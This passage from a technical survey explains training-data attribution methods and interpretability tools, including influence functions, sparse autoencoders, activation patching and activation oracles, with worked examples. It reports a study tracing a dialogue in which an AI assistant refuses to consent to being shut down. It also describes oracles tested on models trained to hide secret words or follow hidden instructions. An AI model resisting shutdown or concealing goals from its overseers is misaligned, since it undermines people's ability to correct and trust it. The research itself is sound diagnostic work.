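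The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data. If moving the parameters in some direction barely raises the loss on the other examples, one example can push them a long way in that direction. Koh and Liang show why this matters with a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Many of the training 7s were harmful for recognising a test 7, because the model treated them as very different from the test image and became less confident that the image was a 7. Pixel similarity makes every training 7 look helpful.

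### Removing one number from an average

The formula is easy to check by hand for a model with one parameter, θ. Suppose the training data are 1, 2 and 9, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(θ − x)². The best estimate is the mean, 4. The test value is 5, so the test loss is ½(4 − 5)² = 0.5.

The gradient for the example 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, and the Hessian is 1. The formula gives dθ/dε = 5, so removing 9 should change the estimate by −5/3, to about 2.33. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The test gradient is 4 − 5 = −1, so the predicted rise in test loss is (1/3)(−1)(−5) = 1.67. The test loss after retraining is ½(1.5 − 5)² = 6.125, a rise of 5.625.

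| Example removed | Predicted estimate | True estimate | Predicted change in test loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.5 | −1.00 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 5.0 | −0.67 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 2.33 | 1.5 | +1.67 | +5.625 |

The formula gets all three signs right. The example also shows the weakness of nearest neighbours, because removing 2, the training value closest to 5, makes the prediction perfect.

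Two approximations cause the error for 9. With extra weight ε on that example, the exact estimate is (4 + 9ε)/(1 + ε), but the formula replaces this curve with the straight line 4 + 5ε. The line doesn't account for the estimate depending on only two examples once 9 is removed, so the predicted movement is a third too small. The formula also treats the test loss as a straight line, although the loss grows with the square of the estimate's error. Even if the estimate moved only to 2.33, the loss would rise by 3.06, not the predicted 1.67.

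Both errors shrink when the example is a small part of the data. With 1,000 numbers in place of three, the predicted movement of the mean would be off by 0.1%. Koh and Liang tested such predictions on a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images. For one misclassified test image, they retrained the classifier without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.

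### Which question the formula answers in a deep network

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters. A deep network usually has many equally good sets, and engineers often stop training before it reaches any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions, so the formula no longer describes a move from one minimum to another. The Hessian is also hard to invert for large models, because a billion parameters give it 10¹⁸ entries and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

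Earlier tests had found that influence estimates for neural networks often disagreed with retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) separated the disagreement into five parts. Three arise because the formula and retraining measure different changes to the model. Retraining from a random start can end at a different solution, while the formula describes a small move from the current one. Practitioners add a constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, which also holds the parameters near their present values. (In the example with 9, λ = 1 would halve the predicted movement.) And if the original training stopped early, further training changes the model even if the data stays the same. The other two parts are errors in the estimate itself, from the straight-line approximation and from solving the equations inexactly.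 Bae and colleagues found that the first three account for most of the disagreement, including in a small two-layer language model.

They therefore define a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the trained parameters θˢ, it finds the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data, the second pushes the model to do worse on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. Influence estimates match this target much better than they match retraining. The table gives the correlations for five networks that classify handwritten digits.

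| Network | Retraining from a random start | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The correlations with retraining are probably noisy. Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, and a typical example has so little effect that ordinary variation between training runs can hide it. Koh and Liang had instead tested the examples with the largest estimated effects.

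Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF, which is not what most users thought they were estimating. They argue that the PBRF still serves many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. That seems right for mislabelled data, where a person can inspect whatever the method finds. It is less reassuring for diagnosis. A developer may want to know whether an unwanted behaviour would have developed at all without certain documents, but the PBRF describes only what happens when someone slightly adjusts the finished model to fit those documents less well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, nevertheless presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the original theory's unrealistic assumptions, and most of the work on language models builds on it.

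### Reaching models with billions of parameters

The revised target replaces the Hessian with G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix and λ is positive. G estimates curvature as if the network's outputs were linear in its parameters. It has no negative eigenvalues, so G + λI always has an inverse. The matrix to invert still has the same dimensions as the Hessian.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation practical with a method called EK-FAC. It treats the layers as independent and splits each layer's curvature into two smaller tables, one for the numbers that enter the layer and one for the gradients at its output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have a million each. EK-FAC then finds the main directions of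 variation in these tables and remeasures how much the gradients vary along each one, which corrects part of the error from the split. It prepares its tables once and uses them for all outputs, whereas the older approach solved the equations again for each output, sometimes in thousands of steps.

The remaining work is calculating a training gradient for each candidate text. Grosse and colleagues reduced this work in two ways. One was to search only texts that shared important words with the output, at the risk of missing influential texts with different wording. The other was to calculate each training gradient once and compare it with dozens of outputs. This let them scan at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, still only a fraction of the pretraining data.

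TRAK and TrackStar use gradient projection instead. They multiply each gradient by a matrix that shortens it from billions of numbers to a much smaller list while keeping similar gradients similar. Researchers can store these lists and later compare them with the list for a new output. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes TRAK and TrackStar as influence methods that estimate curvature with a Gauss-Newton approximation.

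Searching the training data for the words of the output is an alternative that takes much less compute. It can find the likely source of an invented claim, but a match does not show that the text caused the output. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may not change the output, although all 50 are sources. Search can also miss the document that contributed most to a model's habit, because that document may share no distinctive words with the output. Text search and influence functions both require the training data, so outsiders often cannot use either.

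### Influential texts in large models

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One test used a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it enjoys living and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the dialogue but were about other subjects, including the Anglican church after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal talks with its crew before a dangerous manoeuvre. The second was about a man close to death in a desert.

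This fits a wider pattern in which influential texts for larger models resemble the output in theme more than in wording. Grosse and colleagues found this pattern in programming, mathematical reasoning and role-play, and across languages. They conclude that the role-playing answers come from imitating similar behaviour in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning. The influential texts support this conclusion but can't rule out some other computation inside the model.

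They also found that influence was concentrated but not confined to a few documents. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. But no single sequence reached a score of 1 for any of the eight outputs they plotted. At that score, one extra copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. These answers therefore seem to come from many texts together. Deleting the most influential text would probably do little, so an engineer would usually look for what the influential texts have in common.

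Unexpectedly, a training text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A sentence that names a drug and then its side effect should therefore help the model name the side effect when given the drug, but the opposite order should hardly help. A search for the same facts that ignores their order would miss this difference.

All of these findings rest on estimates. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF on small networks and the 810-million-parameter model, but did not retrain the language models without the texts that EK-FAC identified. They do not address how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena of interest, and they expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations inside a model, such as the formation of complex circuits. The dialogues also came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the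 calculations used smaller models that had only been pretrained. The results are therefore much more useful for explaining how such an answer became possible than why the finished assistant gave it.

Grosse and colleagues also filtered the texts they displayed. They marked a text as spurious if nearly all its influence fell on one or two tokens, because such texts often looked irrelevant. They leave open whether those scores were errors or real influence.

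### Tests with retrained models

The linear datamodeling score tests attributions against retraining without a separate run for every example. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the data. They add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, then compare the ranking of these totals with the ranking of the models' actual outputs.

The numbers 1, 2 and 9 illustrate this, with the three possible pairs as subsets. According to the influence scores, the pair 2 and 9 should give the lowest test loss, followed by 1 and 9, and then 1 and 2. After retraining, the pair 1 and 9 has the lowest loss, at zero, and 2 and 9 has the second lowest. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses is 0.5. An investigator using these scores would correctly keep the 9 but would remove the 1 instead of the 2.

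In real tests, two models trained on the same subset can also differ because of random choices during training, so a low score may partly reflect noise in the target. Yu and colleagues argue that agreement with such targets doesn't guarantee that a method will find the documents behind a fact. They built a test called CATT in which the sources are known.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an openly available model, on documents stating invented facts, which the model could only have learned from those documents. In one task, a made-up function always returns the same token. In the other, invented rules send objects to different queues depending on one property, such as whether a vehicle has stalled. The test questions use wording that never appears in the training documents. If N documents state a fact, a method's score is the share of those documents that it ranks in its top N.

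In the function task, TRAK found about 90% of the sources when each fact had one document, but under 10% when it had 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, and the other gradient methods stayed below 35% throughout. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions, TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero. For the queue rules, no gradient method did better than 32%. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did well in every setting. The invented functions and rules had distinctive names and words, which made them easy to match. A fault such as a flattering tone or refusing too often would probably offer fewer such clues.

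Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the usual loss. Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next token. Its gradient is related to that of another loss, the negative log-odds −log[p/(1 − p)], by

∇L(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) · ∇L(negative log-odds)

If the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the factor is 0.01. So the word that states the fact can get almost no weight because the model has learned it well. Averaging over the whole document then mixes this weak signal with noise from all the other words. Plain gradients gave a similarly misleading zero in the earlier example of an output that rises and then levels off.

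Replacing the loss and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document made a large difference. In one setting with irrelevant documents, Yu and colleagues used the simplest method, which multiplies the test and training gradients. Recall rose from 1% to 30% with the top tokens alone, to 35% with the new loss alone, and to 100% with both. This is surprising because Grosse and colleagues found that simple gradient products gave mostly irrelevant texts without a correction for curvature. The choice of loss and tokens may matter as much as the curvature estimate, at least for short factual answers.

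Retraining supports part of this result. On FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of factual questions, Yu and colleagues removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method had found documents the model needed. With the new loss, the largest removal based on TRAK reduced accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% with the old loss. With both changes, the fall grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for simple gradient products. Choosing the top tokens added little once the new loss was in use, so the benefit of that step may depend on how the evidence is spread through a document.

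These tests cover single-token answers, and CATT uses facts from a short round of fine-tuning. Someone investigating a real failure would also not know how many tokens to keep, because they would have no known source to tune the number against. Yu and colleagues warn that document scores may be unreliable for tracing emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to broadly bad behaviour.

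Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared methods on three tasks that are more practical: selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and finding the sources of facts. No method was best at all three, simple baselines were sometimes competitive, and the ranking changed with the details of the test. These results give little basis for using one attribution method for every kind of fault. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging methods by whether they improve decisions about pretraining data. It adds that the examples with the most past influence need not be the ones to train on next, and that learning why they mattered is more useful. A developer repairing a fault also needs to know why examples mattered, because a list of documents isn't a diagnosis until someone identifies the property to change.

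### From an internal component to its training data

In 2026, researchers began to trace parts of a model, as well as its outputs, to training examples. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, replace the test loss in the influence formula with a measure f of how well one component does its job:

I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

They calculate the gradients and curvature only for that component's parameters. A positive score means that giving z more weight should strengthen the component.

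Chen and colleagues' main test concerned induction heads. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head helps continue a repeated pattern. If the text contained A followed by B and A now appears again, the head makes B more likely. Chen and colleagues examined the period of training in which these heads form in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, then repeated that period with at most 10% of the examples changed.

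Blocking the high-influence examples from updating the model delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Blocking or repeating an equal number of random examples had little effect. Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of the same few letters, and someone cleaning a dataset might well have removed them as junk.

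Chen and colleagues then had a language model describe the patterns and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score by about 10% to 16% in the four models. This is a useful check on the diagnosis because the new text shared the structure of the influential examples but not their content.

However, the heads did not depend on a small set of essential documents. They still developed when Chen and colleagues blocked 95% of the examples in the period, and models trained with and without the influential examples eventually reached similar scores. Removing examples changed when the heads formed but did not prevent them from forming. If a harmful component developed in the same way, filtering out its most influential examples might only postpone it.

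When retraining strengthened or weakened the induction heads, the models' ability to use earlier text in the prompt also improved or worsened. Chen and colleagues interpret this as causal evidence that the heads support the ability, but they acknowledge that there could be hidden confounders. For example, repetitive text could have improved the heads and the ability independently. They also applied the method to models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but they lacked the resources to retrain those and only inspected the top-ranked texts.

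A component is a convenient target only if someone has already identified it. For a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, the relevant components may be unknown. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, start instead from 75 learned features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They fit a weighted sum of these features to the model's tendency to begin its answer with "I can't":

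W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X holds the strength of each feature on each prompt, Y holds the log-probability of the refusal phrase, and W holds the resulting weights. Habibi and colleagues then take one training step on a single fine-tuning example and estimate how W changes. W can change because the step alters the features, or because it alters how often the model refuses when the features stay the same. They do this for 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones.

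The weighted sum predicts the model's refusals poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts it was correct 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. On a balanced set of harmful prompts it reached 63.9%, against 50% for guessing. An explanation of how an example changes these weights therefore leaves out most of what determines a refusal. Still, Habibi and colleagues used the method to find examples that mainly affected features other than the intended ones, and retraining without such examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over fine-tuning on the full set. This result is better evidence for the method than the fit of the weighted sum, because it comes from changing the data and retraining.

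## Reading learned features and circuits: theory and its limits

To trace an internal component to its training texts, engineers first have to find the component. They do this with mechanistic interpretability, which also helps with diagnosis directly, because an engineer can switch off a suspected part and see whether the fault disappears. Outsiders can do this with any openly available model, even if its training data is secret. But there may be more than one reasonable way to divide a network into parts, which makes the work difficult.

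### Why a single neuron can be hard to read

A neuron is one number in a layer. The network usually computes it by taking a weighted sum of earlier numbers and applying a fixed function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The obvious way to label a neuron, looking for what the inputs that make it large have in common, often fails. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it appears to have several unrelated meanings.

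The best-known explanation is superposition. Elhage and colleagues propose in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. In a small example, three features, A, B and C, share two neurons. Their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. Multiplying the activation by a feature's direction, number by number, and adding the products gives a reading of that feature's strength.

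| Active features | Activation | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, a cut-off at zero removes the two false readings and leaves the correct one. When A and B are both active, the cut-off correctly removes C, but A and B each appear at half their true strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as if none were active.

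The errors matter little if features rarely occur together. If each feature is active in 1% of cases, independently of the others, then when A is active, another feature is also active only about 2% of the time. A language model may need features for thousands of people, places and technical terms, few of which come up in the same sentence. However, individual neurons become ambiguous. The first neuron has the value −0.5 for both B and C, so its value alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

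*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition in neurons implies polysemantic neurons, but a polysemantic neuron does not prove that a network uses superposition. Suppose two neurons hold just two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both features raise the first neuron's activation, so that neuron looks polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, so taking the dot product of the activations with each direction recovers each feature exactly.

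### Probes

If researchers already know which property they want, they can look for its direction with a probe. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with a network of three neurons. A researcher gets the network to process many texts about cats and averages the activations, which might give (0.8, 0, 0.35). That list defines a "cat" direction. A new text with the activation (0.7, 0.2, 0.3) then scores 0.67, and one with (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08, so the first is more likely to be about cats. More often, researchers fit the direction w and a constant b to labelled examples:

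p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here x is the activation and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. The formula is the same logistic regression that the pneumonia project tried, with activations in place of patient records.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it. For example, activations could reveal whether an arithmetic problem is written in British or American spelling even if the model solves it the same way in both cases. The probe's direction could also represent something that merely accompanies the property, as when a probe for dogs finds a direction for pets in general. To test for a causal role, researchers have to change the activation along that direction and compare the effect with that of random directions, as Li and colleagues did with their vulnerability detector. Probes are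 also limited to properties that someone thought to label.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests causes directly by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the corrupted prompt names the Colosseum instead. The researcher scores each run by the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Say the clean run scores 4 and the corrupted run −2. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and one token replaces the activation with the one saved from the clean run. If the score rises to 2.5, the recovery is

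(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.75

The copied activation therefore restored three quarters of the difference between the prompts. Repeating this for every layer and token maps where the information about the landmark is held as the model processes the prompt. The recovered fractions need not add up to 1, because if the same information passes through ten layers in turn, patching any one of them might recover most of the difference.

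Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run to see how much of the score is lost. The two directions can give completely different results. Suppose two components, A and B, carry information about the landmark.

| How the output depends on A and B | Restoring A in the corrupted run | Corrupting A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Recovers everything | Loses nothing |
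| Both are necessary | Recovers nothing | Loses everything |

In the first case, someone who only corrupted A might conclude that it plays no part, although it can produce the right answer by itself. Someone who only restored A would make the same mistake in the second case. Testing A and B together reveals both situations, but the number of combinations grows quickly, as it does with groups of words.

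The choice of prompts also limits what a patch can explain. These two prompts differ only in the landmark, so patching can locate what makes the model prefer Paris to Rome, but not what makes it name a city at all, because it does that in both runs. Because a patch mixes activations from two prompts, it may also put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce. A large recovery is good evidence that a component can influence the answer, but weaker evidence of how the component normally works.

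### Sparse autoencoders

Patching identifies a place in the network without showing what the numbers there mean. A sparse autoencoder tries to supply a list of meanings without needing labels in advance. In the standard design, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *DECODE*, an encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

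f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU is the cut-off at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one candidate feature, so the decoder simply adds up directions in proportion to their strengths. A common training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Typical autoencoders have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, with fewer than 1% active on any one input.

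The three-feature example shows why the sparsity term helps. The activation (0.5, 0.87) could come from A and B at strength 1 each, or from A and B at 1.5 each and C at 0.5, since equal amounts of all three cancel out. Both descriptions rebuild the activation perfectly, but their total strengths are 2 and 3.5, so the sparsity term favours the first description, which is the correct one.

But even with the right directions, the encoder may not produce that description. For its output for A to be correct both when A appears alone and when A appears with B, B must not affect that output, and the same applies to C. No direction in the plane has zero overlap with both B and C, so a single multiplication followed by a cut-off cannot be correct in every case.

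The sparsity term introduces errors too. If one feature has a true strength of 1 and the autoencoder's estimate is f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Some newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features instead of penalising their strength.

A more serious problem is absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions. Suppose the word "snake" should activate one feature for words that begin with "s" and another for snakes. If the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the sparsity penalty for using both is 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "snake" feature that includes the first letter, and the general "begins with s" feature stays off for that word. An investigator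 who trusts that general feature's label would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter.

Kim and colleagues add that an autoencoder can split one concept into several features with no meaningful boundary between them. For example, two features might each respond to some mathematical terms, with no reason for a term to belong to one or the other. Each feature looks coherent on its own, so a researcher has to compare them to see the problem.

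The features also need labels. People can't label tens of thousands of them by hand, so researchers give a language model the texts that activate each feature most and ask it to describe what they have in common. A second language model then scores the label, for instance by checking whether it can be used to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. A feature that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve" detects misspellings, but a careless label could mention letters and friendship. Kim and colleagues warn that there are no correct answers to check the labels against, and that a low score doesn't show whether the feature or the label is at fault. Their software compares labels and scores from several models and sends doubtful cases to a person. Agreement between models is only a proxy for correctness, because the models may share a bias.

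Early results were encouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many readable features from a one-layer language model. Results on larger models have been less clear. *God Help Us* reports that teams mapping the same model got different features, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection to the label. Sparse autoencoders have also lost to simple baselines on AxBench, a standard test mentioned in *Methodological disaster zone*.

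The method assumes that the network represents things as directions that add together, and that people can understand what those directions stand for. A discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* notes that either assumption could be true without the other. An autoencoder could therefore rebuild activations almost perfectly and still produce features that nobody can interpret.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

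A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. Researchers can trace those steps with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a block of neurons from the block's input instead of reconstructing that input. Researchers then replace the block with the transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads from one fixed direction and writes to others, so they can calculate how much it contributes to a later feature.

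Suppose an earlier feature has strength 2, and the direction it writes to overlaps by 0.6 with the direction a later feature reads. The earlier feature contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the later feature's input. Another earlier feature, with strength 3 and an overlap of −0.1, contributes −0.3. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the input tokens through the features to the logit of one output token.

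The transcoder's prediction is never exact. If a block outputs (5, 2) and the transcoder predicts (4.6, 2.1), the difference of (0.4, −0.1) goes into the graph as an error term. This keeps the totals correct, but no one can interpret the error term. If it contributed another 0.4 to the later feature, the total would be 1.3, and nearly a third of it would be unexplained.

A full graph has too many nodes and arrows to read, so the software works backwards from the output and removes those with the least influence. This may remove many small contributions that together would have mattered. The calculation also holds fixed which earlier tokens each attention head attended to. A graph can therefore show what information a head took from an earlier token but not why it attended to that token, which may be what matters in some failures.

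TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes a result from this work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of that line.

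An active feature could still be a by-product rather than a cause, and the graph describes the substitute model, which may not work the same way as the original. So researchers test the original model by intervening on its features. For the couplet, they would suppress the "rabbit" feature at the line break and see whether the whole line now leads to a different rhyme. If only the last word changed, the evidence that the model had planned the line would be weaker. Researchers can also strengthen a feature. Anthropic had earlier boosted one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude brought up the bridge even where it was irrelevant. This shows that the feature can produce the behaviour when it is unusually strong, but to diagnose a failure, researchers need to show that the feature caused it at the strength it had at the time.

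### Turning activations into text

Reading an attribution graph takes an expert a good deal of work. With an activation oracle, an investigator can instead ask a question in ordinary words. An oracle is a language model that has learned to take another model's activations as part of its input and describe them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. They put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question, and added a saved activation v at each placeholder after the second layer:

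h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula keeps the original activation h and rescales v to the same length as h. Activations from different layers can differ greatly in size, and rescaling puts them all on a scale the oracle can handle.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The last task needs no human labels. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took only 10 hours on one graphics processor.

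They then tried the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and the oracles had not been trained on activations from models like them. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On another task, in which the model followed a hidden instruction, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. But on one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than the best method without access to the model's internals, which had the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is".

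An oracle is also a language model, so it can make up answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main faults of oracles, along with answers too vague to be wrong. It also describes text inversion, where an oracle reconstructs the surrounding words from the activations and answers from those words, as any reader of the prompt could. Such an answer may be correct without revealing anything about the model's internal reasoning.

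To discourage this, they had a language model write new training questions. The model split a chain of thought in two and asked something about the second half that would be hard to answer from the first half's words but might be answerable from the first half's activations. The new questions alone raised the score on their own test, adjusted for guessing, from 0.244 to 0.310. Combined with other changes, they raised it to 0.435, though the oracles still often made things up.

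Accepting an answer only when repeated samples agree improves accuracy. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and accepted only those on which at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but the oracle then answered only 19.4% of the cases. Agreement filters out invented answers that vary from one sample to the next, but not errors that the oracle makes consistently.

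The test format also affects the results. An oracle asked to detect flattery scored 50%, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Comparing the logits for "Yes" and "No" instead gave an AUC of 0.83, so the oracle had picked up useful information that its written answers didn't show. Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles for open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, but note that reading the chain of thought often leads to the same insight.

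In a newer approach, the natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and a second checks the description by trying to rebuild the activation from it. Bauer and colleagues expect this to be a better way to train oracles. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that each statement in it is true. If the first model always described uncertainty as "the user seems to be a student", the second could learn to rebuild the right activation from a false sentence. An investigator can treat text from either method as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the model.

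### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Interventions don't always show which explanation is right. Suppose a network contains two complete routes from a landmark to its city, with no components in common. A researcher who disables everything except the first route finds that the network still answers correctly, and so reports that route as the circuit. Another researcher could do the same with the second route. Researchers call this an identifiability problem, because the evidence fits more than one explanation.

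Different computations can also produce identical outputs. Take two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and an output that should be 1 only when they differ. Two small networks do this:

- Network 1: ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)
- Network 2: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The first adds the inputs and subtracts a correction when both are on. The second compares them in each direction. They give the same outputs for all four on/off combinations of the inputs, so testing those outputs can't distinguish them. For a = 2 and b = 0, however, the first gives 0 and the second gives 2. An explanation that matches everything a model has done so far may therefore fail on inputs outside the range already observed, where people usually need it.

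Even when researchers agree on the component, they may be unsure what it means. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor". Suppose that in its training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that controls the masculine form might then detect either doctors or men. If it detects doctors, the model assigns gender by profession, which a developer might want to repair. If it detects men, the neuron is working correctly. To tell which it detects, a researcher would need sentences that include one without the other, such as a sentence about a man who bakes bread.

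Lee and colleagues argue that many proposed features are inadequate for debugging, because changing one often affects several behaviours, and the same change may work on one input but fail on a similar one. They cite a refusal feature that researchers had found with a sparse autoencoder in chat-formatted text, but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. They conclude that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive of behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

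Researchers can partly test an explanation by treating it as a statistical estimate. A circuit found with one set of prompts is a single sample. If they repeat the search on 20 new sets and a component turns up in 19, it is probably not an accident of the prompts. A component that turns up in only seven deserves less trust. Researchers also need a rival explanation to test against, such as that a suspected direction matters no more than a random one. If that were true, the chance of it having a bigger effect than all of 20 random directions would be 1 in 21, or about 5%.

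That calculation holds only if the researcher chose the direction beforehand. Someone who tests all 16,384 features of an autoencoder at a 1% false-alarm rate should expect about 164 to pass by luck. A fair comparison repeats the entire search on a control, such as a network with random weights. Sparse autoencoders can extract features that look readable from such a network too. None of these checks resolves the case of two complete routes, because both are real. The researcher should then report both, and an engineer who wants to remove the behaviour would have to change both.

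### Whether neurons were readable all along

Researchers built much of this machinery because they had concluded that neurons were too tangled to read directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conclusion was mistaken. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the early evidence for tangled neurons. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is still to come.

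His main example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. These findings are good evidence for the new label because they cover images unrelated to cats or cars. In a stricter test, people who knew only the label would predict the neuron's response to new images.

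Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99% to 100% were in the improved version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition results from a shortage of neurons, neurons in the smaller versions should respond to mixtures of unrelated things. He found instead that they responded to broader concepts, with one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. This experiment is more direct evidence about the theory than a relabelled neuron is, though it concerns image models and relies on his judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

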